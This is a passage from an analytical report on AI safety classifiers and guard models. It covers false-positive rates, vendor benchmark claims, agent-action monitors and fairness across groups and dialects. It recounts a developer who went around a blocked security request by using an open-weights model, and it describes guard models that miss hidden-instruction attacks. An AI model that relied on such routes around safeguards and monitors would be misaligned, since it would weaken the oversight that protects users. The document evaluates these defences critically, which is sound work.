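Anthropic tells users to expect "high fallback rates" in cybersecurity, even though the models can help with routine tasks. The classifiers also check files, search results and saved memories, so a user can trigger a block without typing anything suspicious. Switching back to Fable may trigger another block, because the original request is still in the conversation.

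At launch, Anthropic did not charge for requests that it blocked before Fable produced any output. It now charges for them in some categories, to make repeated testing of the safeguards more expensive for attackers. At Fable 5.1's base price of $10 per million input tokens, a blocked request containing a 100,000-token biology document would cost about $1. The user would pay separately for the Opus answer, although Anthropic gives a credit for part of the cost of switching models.

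Anthropic says it chose these categories because they had the lowest false-positive rates as of September. But if it uses the system card's definition, those rates don't count people the policy blocks on purpose. The toxicologist, for example, would pay for a blocked question even though it had nothing to do with an attack.

### Verified access for professionals

Anthropic offers professionals a way to avoid some of the classifiers. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved users Claude models with more permissive biology safeguards. Its Cyber Verification Program offers similar access for security work on Opus models, and in September the company planned to add Mythos 5.1.

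Anthropic can then make exceptions for people whose profession it has checked, as a hospital can for staff who log in to its assistant. But an approved user could still misuse the model or lose control of their account. Independent researchers and small companies may also find it harder to prove who they are and what they do.

./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a blog post by a senior product engineer outside the programme, describes asking Claude Code to find easy security improvements in his own product. Claude Code found a problem that could be fixed in one line, and then the safeguards stopped the work. To apply for an exemption, he would have had to wait several business days, give up any exemption from data retention and submit an identity document, with no guarantee of approval.

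He used a model with openly available weights instead, and reports that it confirmed the problem, fixed it and checked the fix. He argues that criminals can do the same, so the safeguards mostly obstruct people who follow the rules.

This is one person's account, but if he described the request correctly, the block was a false positive by Anthropic's own definition, because its policy treats patching a known flaw as harmless. He also wanted to test whether published attack code could work against his product. That request is harder to judge because an attacker would ask for the same thing.

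His argument about criminals is stronger for simple tasks like this one, where a freely available model is good enough, than for tasks that only the most capable models can do. A broad classifier blocks both kinds, though Anthropic worries most about the second.

### The release pause in November

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would hold back the general release of new frontier models until it had better misuse filters. Fable 5.2 remained available. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company wants its safety and security measures to keep up with development.

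Amodei also postponed training the next model by at least six weeks. He said he could extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). This separate measure concerns the model's alignment and protection from theft as well as its misuse.

In *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Nolan (2026) reports that Amodei said no safety incident prompted the pause. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. The announcement came as safety researchers were criticising the company for speeding up AI development. Anthropic's share price rose by about 7% that morning.

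In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects stopping AI development altogether, but argues that companies must slow down enough to steer it safely. For general releases, this reverses the order Anthropic chose in June, when it released the model first and improved the filters later.

One reason for the change may be that the June approach gets harder to sustain as models improve. Anthropic took two months to narrow Fable 5's biology classifier. Less than a month later, it released a model that was better at hacking and had a wider safety margin for cybersecurity. If each new model needs a wider margin before Anthropic has finished narrowing the previous model's, some professionals may never get full use of a Fable model.

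### Was releasing early worth the false positives?

Anthropic's approach is easier to defend than the giraffe question suggests. Biologists whose questions went to Opus 4.8 still got answers from a capable model, and refusing those questions outright would have been much harder to defend. People in most other fields got a better model weeks or months earlier than they otherwise would have. A narrower classifier in June might have let through the kind of research Anthropic feared.

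However, the drawbacks fell mostly on people other than those who benefited. Programmers and office workers could use the new model almost without interruption, while biologists and security specialists paid the same price but often had their work handed to another model. Anthropic earned revenue from the early release, so it had a commercial reason to consider the tradeoff worthwhile.

Most of the evidence in favour also comes from Anthropic. It is the only source for the under-5% figure, the 85% reduction, how long a delay it avoided, and the comparison of false positives between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Outside tests confirm that the launch classifiers blocked a lot of harmless science, but nobody outside the company has shown how much misuse the classifiers prevented.

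The August repair could support either side, depending on whether the new classifier catches as many dangerous requests as the old one. If it does, most of the biology fallbacks in June and July protected nobody, although Anthropic may not have been able to build the better classifier any sooner. If it catches fewer, Anthropic achieved part of the 85% reduction by giving up some safety. Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with employee-like access. They could run both classifiers on the same set of biology questions and publish how often each one flags harmless questions and misses dangerous ones.

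## Do vendors' accuracy claims hold up in independent tests?

Vendors' accuracy figures are usually correct for the tests that produced them, but they are a poor guide to results elsewhere. Llama Guard 3 scored 94% on one of Meta's own tests and 16% on an outside test of agents' actions. The tests used different material and different definitions of harm, so both scores could be correct.

### Llama Guard 3's score of 0.939

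In its model card for Llama Guard 3, Meta reports an F1 of 0.939 and a false-positive rate of 4.0%. Both figures are for English replies, judged under the MLCommons hazard list that Meta trained the model to apply. Microsoft's hosted copy of the card describes the test set as internal, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

Meta later published much lower figures for Llama Guard 3. The model card for its successor, *Llama Guard 4 12B*, compares the two models on another in-house set of replies. Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of harmful English replies, wrongly flagged 11% of harmless ones and had an F1 of 61%. The improvements Meta lists imply that Llama Guard 3 caught about 65%, wrongly flagged about 14% and had an F1 of about 53%.

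Some of that fall occurred because harmful replies were rarer in the second test, which lowers F1 even if error rates stay the same. The results fit a harmful share of about 43% in the first test and about 15% in the second. But at 15%, Llama Guard 3's original error rates would still have given an F1 of about 0.86, so the model must also have made more mistakes on the second test. In that test, Meta gave equal weight to thirteen categories, including defamation and elections, which it says may require up-to-date facts to judge.

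Independent test results mostly fall between Meta's two results. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama Guard 3 on six public sets of prompts and five public sets of replies.

| Test of Llama Guard 3 | F1 | Harmful items caught | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's first internal test, replies | 93.9% | 93.1% | 4.0% |
| Meta's later internal test, replies | About 53% | About 65% | About 14% |
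| Hu's Safety-Flag | – | 65.5% | 4.8% |
| Choi and colleagues, six sets of prompts | 78.9% on average | – | – |
| Choi and colleagues, five sets of replies | 66.8% on average | – | – |

Meta's claim of a low false-positive rate has held up better than its claim of high recall. The individual scores behind the averages range from 45.1% on one set of replies to 98.9% on HarmBench prompts. HarmBench contains only harmful requests, so a classifier that flagged everything would score 100% on it.

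### When the test applies a different policy

Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, ran 14 guard models on 79,331 English prompts from four public sets. Some well-known models did very badly:

| Guard model | Harmful prompts caught | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B, "Controversial" counted as unsafe | 84.0% | 68.8% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B, "Controversial" counted as safe | 46.8% | 89.1% |
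| NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety 8B | 77.3% | 74.9% |
| WildGuard | 73.8% | 72.9% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 45.5% | 82.2% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 33.3% | 78.5% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 24.9% | 80.7% |

Harsh and colleagues conclude that many widely used guard models are dangerously lenient and recommend Qwen3Guard, but their test's labels don't support such a firm conclusion. About 73% of the "harmful" prompts are snippets of web text labeled harmful because Perspective, Google's old comment scorer, rated them above 0.5 on at least one of seven scales. All the "harmless" prompts come from the same collection and scored lower. The test therefore largely measures agreement with Perspective, whose scores have changed a lot between versions.

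Llama Guard 4's results by category fit this explanation. It caught 81% of the violent prompts and 82% of those about suicide, but only 12% of the profanity, which its policy doesn't forbid. But the model also caught only 21% of the threats, which its policy does cover, so different rules can't account for every miss.

Harsh and colleagues also tried other cut-offs for the Perspective scores. Raising the cut-off from 0.3 to 0.7 reduced the share of prompts counted as harmful from 91% to 25%. Qwen3Guard's precision fell from 97% to 34%, although its verdicts had not changed.

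Qwen3Guard rates content "Safe", "Controversial" or "Unsafe", according to Mozilla.ai's *Qwen3Guard* documentation. It ranked first in Harsh and colleagues' comparison when they counted "Controversial" as unsafe, but it also flagged about 46% of the harmless prompts, which would make most chatbots unusable. When they counted "Controversial" as safe, it dropped to tenth.

A second outside test also found many misses. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026), a study by Microsoft staff, tested three guard models on 13 public datasets. On average, Qwen3Guard 8B missed 46% of the items it should have flagged and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b missed 49%, with false-positive rates of 7% and 6%. However, only two of the datasets consist of plainly harmful requests, and many of the others test for hidden instructions, which are a different problem.

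The F1 score of 79.9% that OpenAI reported for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b on ToxicChat could still be accurate, because each tester's score depends partly on how well their policy matches the dataset's labels.

The results from Choi and colleagues show how misleading a single test can be. These are F1 scores for prompts, with the other public sets averaged:

| Classifier | OpenAI's public test | Five other public sets | Finance, medicine and law |
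|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 79.0% | 28.2% | 0.5% |
| Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety | 80.6% | 41.6% | 14.1% |
| Google's ShieldGemma 9B | 79.2% | 66.2% | 17.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 79.1% | 78.9% | 71.1% |
| WildGuard | 72.0% | 86.7% | 84.4% |
| ExpGuard | 77.3% | 87.3% | 93.3% |

The first four perform similarly on OpenAI's test. OpenAI labelled that test using its own categories, such as hate, sex, violence and self-harm, and Azure's four main categories are almost the same. The other sets contain many harms that those categories leave out. The endpoint's 0.5% would matter to a bank, though a buyer who wants to block only hate and sexual content could reasonably ignore it. *GuardSet-X* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that many guard-model benchmarks have similar gaps because their harm categories were devised ad hoc instead of being based on real safety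 policies.

### ExpGuard and the advantage of a home test

The last column of that table comes from a test that Choi and colleagues built at the Korean university KAIST and the online bank KakaoBank. They wanted to find harmful requests that only a specialist would recognise. One is for ways to obscure high "haircuts" in asset valuations. A haircut is a reduction in an asset's value to allow for risk, and hiding it could mislead investors.

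The researchers collected 2,646 technical terms from Wikipedia and had GPT-4o write harmful prompts around them. They made the harmless prompts from Wikipedia articles. Three other language models then labelled the items, and the researchers kept only those that at least two models put in the same category. The test has 964 financial, 771 medical and 540 legal items.

Team members with banking experience checked the financial labels and agreed closely with the language models. No doctor or lawyer checked the other labels. Some labels are debatable. One "harmful" prompt asks how to do arbitrage betting, which means backing every outcome with different bookmakers to guarantee a profit. Choi and colleagues concede that this isn't always illegal.

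ExpGuard, the team's own guard model, came first with an F1 of 93.3%, but the team had trained it on thousands of examples made in the same way as the test. When they retrained it without the specialist examples, its F1 fell to 85.3%, barely above WildGuard's 84.4%. Almost all of its lead came from training on similar material. This is a good reason to train a classifier on a bank's own subject matter, but weaker evidence that ExpGuard would score 93% on real customers' questions. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic prompts may not capture the variety of live ones.

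Public test sets create a similar problem when vendors train on them or on closely related data. Mozilla.ai's *Nemotron Content Safety* documentation reports an F1 score of 85.3% on the Aegis test for NVIDIA's four-billion-parameter reasoning model and 76.5% for Llama Guard 3. It marks NVIDIA's score with a contamination warning, and NVIDIA's *Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B* (2026) lists the second version of the company's Aegis data among the model's references. On a set of jailbreak requests without such a warning, Llama Guard 3 scored higher, at 89.1% against 83.4% for NVIDIA's model.

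### Easy harmless items, rare harm and changing products

A vendor can also get a low false-positive rate by testing on harmless items that nobody would mistake for harmful ones. NVIDIA reports false-positive rates of 2.3%, 5.8% and 0.1% for its newer Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety on three general-purpose tests of how well models understand images and documents. On XSTest, whose safe prompts contain alarming words, NVIDIA reports an accuracy of 75% and an F1 of 0.77. If NVIDIA used the standard 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts, those scores mean the model flagged about 40% of the safe ones.

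Mozilla.ai found a similar weakness in NVIDIA's reasoning model, which flagged 26% of the safe prompts in XSTest and 67% of those in OR-Bench. Llama Guard 3 flagged far fewer on both tests.

Most of these tests also contain a far higher share of harmful content than real traffic. Suppose Llama Guard 3 kept the error rates from Meta's first test in a product where 0.5% of messages are harmful. Out of a million messages, it would catch 4,655 of the 5,000 harmful ones and wrongly flag 39,800 others. Its F1 score would fall from 0.94 to 0.19.

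Published scores for hosted services such as OpenAI's moderation endpoint can also go out of date, because the vendor may have replaced the classifier since the test. A downloaded model stays the same until the deployer replaces it, so its scores are easier to check years later.

### The Artificial Analysis comparison

In June 2026, Artificial Analysis compared guard models, OpenAI's endpoint and two general-purpose models on 7,232 prompts. NVIDIA was its partner and had several models in the comparison, although Artificial Analysis says it carried out the analysis independently. The test covered only prompts, so the results don't show how well the classifiers check replies.

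| Test set | Prompts used | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 5,083 | Real users of a public chatbot; about 7% toxic |
| WildGuardTest | 1,699 | A mixture of human-written and synthetic prompts |
| XSTest | 450 | Hand-written safe and unsafe prompts that resemble each other |

Artificial Analysis ran every model on the same prompts and published its instructions in full, so a rival vendor can repeat the test. It also reported recall and specificity separately.

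The headline score weights the three test sets equally, so one XSTest prompt counts roughly eleven times as much as one ToxicChat prompt, even though ToxicChat is the closest of the three to real traffic. The choice of tests suited NVIDIA, which already uses WildGuardTest and XSTest on its own model card. WildGuard also had its usual advantage on WildGuardTest.

Artificial Analysis wrote the policy for the models that need one. It gave ShieldGemma a single guideline that covers more than the four harms Google designed the model for, so a low score could be due to the guideline as much as the model. Artificial Analysis describes the test as less than a full benchmark launch, and the results are more useful for drawing up a shortlist than for choosing a winner.

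### Guard models that check agents' actions

An agent can cause harm through steps that each look ordinary, such as opening a settings file, installing a package and uploading a log. In Meta's internal test of tool use, which covers web searches and code interpreter abuse, Llama Guard 3 caught 88% of harmful replies and wrongly flagged 18% of harmless ones. Two studies from 2026 tested guard models on longer records of agents at work and got very different results.

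Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *BraveGuard*, had an agent called OpenClaw attempt risky computer tasks with four different main models. They then gave each guard model the complete record, including the user's request, every tool call and its result, and the final answer. The table shows the share of unsafe records that each one caught:

| Guard model | Agent on GPT-5.5 | Agent on Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Agent on Gemini 3.1 Pro | Agent on Qwen3-235B |
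|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.6% | 0.5% | 7.0% | 3.1% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 1.0% | 1.1% | 4.1% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.4, instructed to act as a judge | 85.1% | 82.9% | 88.1% | 85.9% |
| Llama Guard, retrained by Feng and colleagues | 92.8% | 82.9% | 90.6% | 90.8% |

Some of the researchers work at Alibaba, which makes Qwen3Guard, so they had no obvious reason to make it look bad. The team drew 32 attack methods and 28 kinds of risk from 110 papers, turned them into 7,308 tasks and had OpenClaw attempt them. They then labelled the record of each attempt as a whole and retrained the guard models on these labelled records. The retraining shows that the problem lay mainly in what the guard models had learned.

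The retrained models raised many false alarms, which the headline figures obscure. The results for the agent on GPT-5.5 imply that the retrained Llama Guard flagged about 47% of the safe records and GPT-5.4 about 57%. These rates are rough because there were only about 68 safe records, but they are too high for a company to let either model stop its agents automatically.

In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in chat-trained guard models. On three sets of complete records, Llama Guard 3 had an average F1 of 15.7% and Qwen3Guard 19.1%. StepGuard, the team's own model, scored 83.3%, and GPT-5.4 scored 84.4%. The team trained StepGuard on pairs of records that were identical up to one risky step, where the agent acted dangerously in one and safely in the other. They based the training data on the tools and risks in ATBench, one of the three test sets, but StepGuard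 scored lowest on that set.

StepGuard can also check an action before the agent takes it. On TS-Bench-Dojo, a test of single actions, it scored 93.0%, while Llama Guard 3 scored 26.1% and Qwen3Guard scored zero. But on a companion test, TS-Bench-Harm, Llama Guard 3 scored higher than StepGuard, 82.3% to 75.2%. This is probably because users in TS-Bench-Harm openly ask for something harmful, which a chat-trained model can recognise, while the danger in TS-Bench-Dojo comes from instructions hidden in what the agent reads.

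Zheng and colleagues then attached StepGuard to a working agent. Across two tests of hidden instructions, it reduced successful attacks by 77% and lowered the agent's score on ordinary tasks by only 2.8 points. In a third test, in which users asked for harmful actions, the score for malicious behaviour fell from 22.8 to 3.4, but the completion rate on harmless tasks also fell, from 70.9% to 52.8%.

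Determined attackers have got past every kind of classifier, including those with excellent scores on ordinary tests.

### A test that a buyer can run

None of these comparisons includes Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails or Google's Model Armor, so a company considering either product needs its own evidence. Even for a model with many published scores, a test on the company's own traffic is more informative than those scores.

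1. **Ask what is behind the vendor's number.** Mozilla.ai's *Benchmarks & Model Cards* treats two scores as comparable only if the testers used the same version of the data, the same label mapping, metric and threshold rule, and the same test software. The buyer should also ask what share of the test was harmful and whether the vendor trained on similar data.
2. **Collect recent messages.** If users wrote them after the vendor released the model, they can't have been in its training data. A hosted model may have changed since, so the buyer should record the test date. A random sample of about 3,000 messages can measure false positives. The buyer also needs about 300 harmful messages to measure misses, and should find them through user reports and several different classifiers. If one candidate found them all, the test would favour that candidate.
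3. **Label first.** Two people should label each message under the product's own policy before they see any classifier's verdict. The team should also decide in advance what to do with ratings such as "Controversial".
4. **Run every candidate on the same messages.** The test should use the product's real software and settings. For an agent, it should use complete records in the format that the agent actually produces.
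5. **Measure what reaches the user.** The main model already refuses some harmful requests, so a classifier that catches only those adds little. Meta found in some internal tests that checking prompts prevented more violations than checking replies but also led to more refusals. A buyer should therefore try both positions.

With 300 harmful messages, a measured recall of 80% has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points. The buyer can detect smaller differences between two classifiers by counting the messages on which they disagree. Suppose classifiers A and B both catch 220 of the 300, only A catches another 30, only B catches another 12, and both miss 38. A's recall is 83% and B's is 77%. If the two were equally good, a split of the 42 disagreements at least this uneven would happen by chance only about 1% of the time.

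The buyer can then compare the options, including no classifier, based on the actual share of harmful content in its traffic and its own estimate of how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If it chooses a classifier, it should run it silently on live traffic before letting it block anyone.

After launch, the company needs two kinds of check. It can send the same 500 labelled messages to the classifier every week and count the verdicts that change. Since the messages are fixed, any change must come from the classifier or the software around it. The company also needs to label a new random sample every month, because users may start to write about subjects the fixed set doesn't cover.

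Some companies have promised customers that staff won't read their messages, so they can't check a classifier by labelling a fresh sample. Faulkner and colleagues tested an alternative: they trained a second model on public labelled data to predict whether each of the classifier's verdicts was right. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the best version was correct for 83% of the verdicts, compared with 69% for simply assuming that the classifier was always right. With Qwen3Guard, the figures were 79% and 68%, but the best version helped on only six of the 13 test sets.

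When the second model received a scrambled numerical fingerprint of each message instead of the text, the improvement shrank to three percentage points for gpt-oss-safeguard and disappeared for Qwen3Guard. A company that lets neither people nor a second model read its customers' messages therefore has little way of knowing how often its classifier is wrong.

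## Do classifiers treat groups, dialects and languages equally?

A classifier that is accurate on average can still block harmless messages about one group far more often than harmless messages about another, or miss more of the abuse aimed at one group. Auditors have found both problems in commercial services, but the size of the gap, and sometimes which group fares worse, depends on the service and the measure of fairness.

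### Three tests of fairness

A classifier can pass one test of fairness and fail another. Three tests matter most here:

- Equal error rates: the classifier wrongly flags the same share of harmless texts about each group, and misses the same share of harmful ones.
- Equal scores after a swap: the score stays the same when a tester changes only the group named in a sentence, for example from "Being Muslim is fun" to "Being Christian is fun".
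- Equal protection: the classifier catches the same share of the abuse that each group actually receives, which may differ from the abuse in a test set.

Suppose a classifier catches 90% of open insults and 30% of coded ones, and wrongly flags 5% of harmless texts, whichever group they mention. Open insults make up 80% of the abuse that group A receives but only 20% of the abuse that group B receives.

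| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse caught | 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78% | 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 30% = 42% |
| Harmless texts flagged | 5% | 5% |

This classifier passes the swap test because changing the group's name doesn't change the score, but it catches much less of the abuse aimed at group B. The company could raise the score of every text about group B until the classifier caught 78% of that abuse too. The classifier would then protect both groups equally but fail the swap test. It would also flag more harmless texts about group B, perhaps 15% instead of 5%, so the error rates would still be unequal.

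The company's choice matters because false positives and misses hurt different people. A false positive harms the speaker, such as a gay teenager whose question about coming out gets blocked. When a classifier misses abuse, the person harmed is the target, who may be a stranger the user wants to harass or a user insulted by the chatbot.

Most audits record which group a text mentions but not who wrote it. If a classifier flags too many harmless texts about Jewish people, Jewish users probably suffer more than others, but these audits don't measure that. Tests of dialect come closer to measuring harm to the writer.

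### Five commercial services in 2024

In the largest of these audits, *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent more than five million queries to services from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and to Perspective, the comment scorer from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. The tests ran from March to August 2024 and covered eight groups: Asian, Black, disabled, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQIA+ and Muslim people, and women.

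Two of the four datasets, Civil Comments and HateXplain, contain mostly open abuse. The other two, SBIC and ToxiGen, focus on implicit hate, which relies on stereotypes and hints instead of slurs. ToxiGen is partly machine-generated. Each cell in the table gives the false-positive rate, then the miss rate.

| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% / 8.1% | 44.2% / 20.0% | 12.9% / 25.1% | 7.2% / 51.9% |
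| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 17.1% / 25.6% | 41.1% / 8.9% | 9.0% / 53.4% | – |
| Perspective | 3.3% / 20.9% | 42.3% / 20.6% | 21.8% / 55.0% | 1.2% / 75.4% |
| Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% / 28.1% | 61.2% / 10.3% | 32.0% / 42.0% | 16.4% / 63.9% |
| Google's Natural Language service | 58.4% / 1.8% | 76.8% / 4.0% | 50.3% / 22.4% | 39.1% / 35.5% |

The table omits OpenAI's error rates on ToxiGen because the published figures don't match its published accuracy.

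Perspective missed three quarters of the hateful texts in ToxiGen, partly because the threshold was high. Given one hateful and one harmless text, it scored the hateful one higher 83% of the time. It flagged only 1.2% of the harmless texts, so a deployer could have lowered the threshold and caught more hate without many more false alarms.

The low error rates on Civil Comments may be misleading. Jigsaw published that dataset, and its own figures for Perspective are about as good as this audit's, but Perspective did much worse on the other three datasets. In *Watching the Watchers*, a preliminary study of the other four services, Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer (2024) suspected that Amazon had trained its classifier on the same comments.

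The services tended to flag too many harmless texts about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people. They tended to miss hate against disabled, Asian and Latino people, which the researchers attribute to a shortage of such examples in training data. The gaps differed between services. On ToxiGen, Perspective separated hateful from harmless texts best when they were about women, the group on which OpenAI did worst.

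Google's service had the most extreme result. The ToxiGen sample included 400 texts about Jewish people, half of them toxic. The service labelled 385 of the 400 as toxic, so it must have wrongly flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

### What the swap test found

For the swap test, Hartmann and colleagues replaced each of 34 words for marginalised groups with a counterpart for a dominant group. Averaged over the five services, "Being Muslim is fun" scored 0.42 for toxicity and "Being Christian is fun" scored 0.36. The bias could also go the other way, as when "Being Asian is fun" scored 0.21 and "Being White is fun" scored 0.33.

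Overall, the strongest bias was against LGBTQIA+ people, and it appeared at every service. The word "gay" raised scores by an average of 0.24 over its counterpart, while the label "LGBTQ+" raised them by only 0.05. The researchers suspect that most training sentences with "gay" were labeled "hateful", the same kind of problem that OpenAI's team had with "all immigrants".

The swap test ranked the services differently than the error rates did. Amazon had some of the lowest error rates but showed the largest bias in the swap test, against Muslim and Jewish people. This bias appeared in harmless texts but not in hateful ones. Google had the highest false-positive rates, yet swapping "Muslim" for "Christian" changed its scores surprisingly little. OpenAI's service showed the least bias in the swap test.

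Google's odd results may come from the categories its service scores, although Hartmann and colleagues don't suggest this in their 2024 study. The service scores topics as well as abuse, and its categories include "Religion & belief" and "Health". For each service, the researchers used the highest score among the categories they considered relevant. If they included those two, a harmless sentence about a synagogue or a wheelchair could have counted as toxic, and swapping one religion for another would have changed the score little. They reported that the pattern held with different sets of categories, but they couldn't rule out a mistake of their own.

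Swapping words can also produce odd sentences. One example from HateXplain became a complaint about the "christian world" attacking Christians. The test had only 31 sentence pairs about disability, too few to support a conclusion.

The researchers read 928 false positives and 1,086 misses from ToxiGen and HateXplain to find out why the services made mistakes. They also hid words in each text to estimate how much each word contributed to the score.

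Neutral mentions of a group made up 15–27% of the recorded causes of false positives at four of the services and 6% at Perspective. Counter-speech, which quotes or criticises hate to oppose it, made up 6–9%, and slurs reclaimed by members of a group made up as much as 10%. Implicit hate made up 19–28% of the recorded causes of false negatives, and friendly words such as "lucky" and "health" lowered some scores.

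The researchers judged 2–13% of the supposed false positives to be hateful and 7–12% of the supposed misses to be harmless, so part of the measured error comes from the datasets' labels.

### Which service is fairest?

Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion about two of the services. Google's looked fairest and OpenAI's looked least fair, especially on comments about sexual orientation. The study compared the services from OpenAI, Perspective, Google and Clarifai on comments that each mentioned a single group, and on political comments from Reddit.

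They used a different test, called demographic parity, which requires the classifier to flag the same share of texts about every group, whether or not the texts are harmful. A service that flags 95% of the texts about each group would pass, while an error-free classifier would fail if 30% of the comments about gay people were abusive and only 10% of those about straight people were.

Google's service flagged a larger share of comments than the others, which can produce both high parity and many false positives. Achara and Chhabra concede that some of Google's 16 categories may have nothing to do with safety. Their comparison also included a baseline that labelled comments at random, and it scored as very fair. A good parity score is therefore of little use to a buyer without error rates for each group.

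The researchers also compared only comments that portrayed their groups in similar terms, which removes some of this problem, and Google still did best. When they raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, some fairness scores improved and others got worse. Anyone who changes the threshold therefore has to repeat both the fairness and accuracy tests.

### What newer audits cover

Several of these results are for products that have since changed. Both teams tested OpenAI's endpoint before the company replaced the model behind it in September 2024, and Perspective closes at the end of this month. Microsoft and Amazon now also offer Azure AI Content Safety and Bedrock Guardrails, which neither team tested.

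Some newer products are harder to audit. *Poly-Guard* (2025) notes that Azure AI Content Safety and Bedrock Guardrails did not return explicit scores. Without scores, a swap test can detect only differences large enough to change the verdict. For example, it would miss a rise from 0.10 to 0.45 if both scores were below the threshold for flagging.

Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's newer model on about 6,000 items from 13 public datasets in *GuardEval*. They say a full audit of demographic fairness was outside the study's scope, but they compared error rates between groups for GGuard, a guard model they built from Google's Gemma 3.

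GGuard wrongly flagged 21% of harmless items overall. Compared with content about nonbinary people, the rate was 45–49 percentage points higher for content about Black or African people and Muslims, and 36–38 points higher for content about Middle Eastern and LGBTQ+ people. The share of harmful items it missed differed much less between groups, by under 12 points on average, so most of the unfairness affected people who wanted to discuss these groups.

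In the first version of their paper, Machlovi and colleagues claimed that diverse data improved "safety, fairness, and robustness", but the revised abstract no longer mentions fairness. The study doesn't break down results by group for OpenAI's model, so it can't show whether the replacement treats groups more equally than the old model did.

### Dialects

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) reported that classifiers were wrongly flagging African American English as offensive. Features of the dialect were correlated with the "hateful" label in training data, so a model could learn to treat those features as evidence of hate. In 2024, Hartmann and colleagues still attributed 5–7% of the causes of false positives to dialect at four of the five services they studied.

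*Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) tested filters that screen prompts for image generators. GPT-5.4 rewrote each of 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless prompts from standard American English into five dialects. NSFW-T and LatentGuard are research filters, and the OpenAI filter is the company's moderation endpoint. Each cell gives the share of harmless prompts flagged, then the share of harmful prompts caught.

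| Variety of English | NSFW-T | LatentGuard | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% / 71.6% | 3.8% / 37.3% | 0.2% / 30.0% |
| African American | 32.4% / 88.1% | 8.1% / 52.4% | 0.1% / 26.9% |
| Chicano | 43.8% / 76.1% | 2.8% / 45.2% | 0.2% / 28.2% |
| Singaporean | 21.3% / 74.1% | 8.6% / 41.9% | 0.3% / 28.5% |
| Indian | 15.7% / 69.4% | 1.3% / 34.6% | 0.2% / 29.8% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% / 73.2% | 6.5% / 41.7% | 0.2% / 25.4% |

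NSFW-T's errors mainly harm dialect speakers. It scored a description of an unmade bed and a laptop at 0.07 in standard English and 0.69 in African American English. But it flagged fewer harmless prompts in Jamaican English than in standard English, so dialect speakers don't all face the same problem.

LatentGuard's false positives roughly doubled for African American and Singaporean English, which harms speakers of these dialects because more of their harmless prompts are flagged. Kim and colleagues also describe LatentGuard as over-flagging harmful prompts in dialect, which is an odd criticism because a filter is supposed to flag harmful prompts.

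OpenAI's endpoint hardly ever flagged a harmless prompt in any dialect, but it caught slightly fewer harmful prompts in English dialects than in standard English. The gap was larger in German, where it caught 31.9% of harmful prompts in the standard language and 24.1% in Bavarian. But the endpoint also missed about 70% of harmful prompts in standard English, which affects far more people than the few extra percentage points missed in dialect.

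The researchers checked whether the filters were reacting to dialect or just to unusual spelling. They added typos to each standard prompt until a language model's numerical representation of it had shifted as much as it did when the prompt was written in dialect. Typos barely changed NSFW-T's false-positive rate, so it was responding to dialect. For OpenAI's endpoint, typos alone accounted for 2.8 of the 4.6 points lost in Jamaican English.

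No native speakers wrote or checked the dialect prompts. The researchers had a second model translate them back and found that the meaning had survived, but this check doesn't show whether anyone would write that way. A model imitating a dialect may use more of its features than a real speaker would, which could exaggerate the gap.

### Languages

Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026), in *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, tested three versions of Llama Guard on requests for false news articles, based on claims that fact-checkers in eight regions had found to be false. Researchers from those regions translated them into eight languages, and software inserted the names of countries, cities and public figures from around the world. This produced 669,280 requests, with the same set in every language.

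| Language | Flagged by Llama Guard 2 | Flagged by Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Urdu | 10.2% | 50.3% |
| Arabic | 5.0% | 46.7% |
| English | 6.1% | 42.6% |
| Nepali | 4.0% | 42.2% |
| French | 8.3% | 37.8% |
| Turkish | 7.6% | 33.8% |
| Farsi | 4.7% | 31.9% |
| Igbo | 2.4% | 9.1% |

The researchers think a classifier should flag all of these requests, but many break no rule in Llama Guard's policy. One asks for an article claiming that full-time jobs fell throughout Joe Biden's presidency, which isn't defamation or false information about voting. The 42.6% for English is therefore a poor measure of the classifier's accuracy. The comparison between languages is more reliable because it uses the same requests. Native speakers judged 98.6% of a sample of the Igbo names correctly translated, so mistranslated names are unlikely to explain the gap.

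Llama Guard 3 flagged far more requests than its predecessor, mainly because Meta had added a defamation category. That category worked fairly well in English but did little for Igbo speakers, so the gap between the two languages grew from 3.7 percentage points to 33.5.

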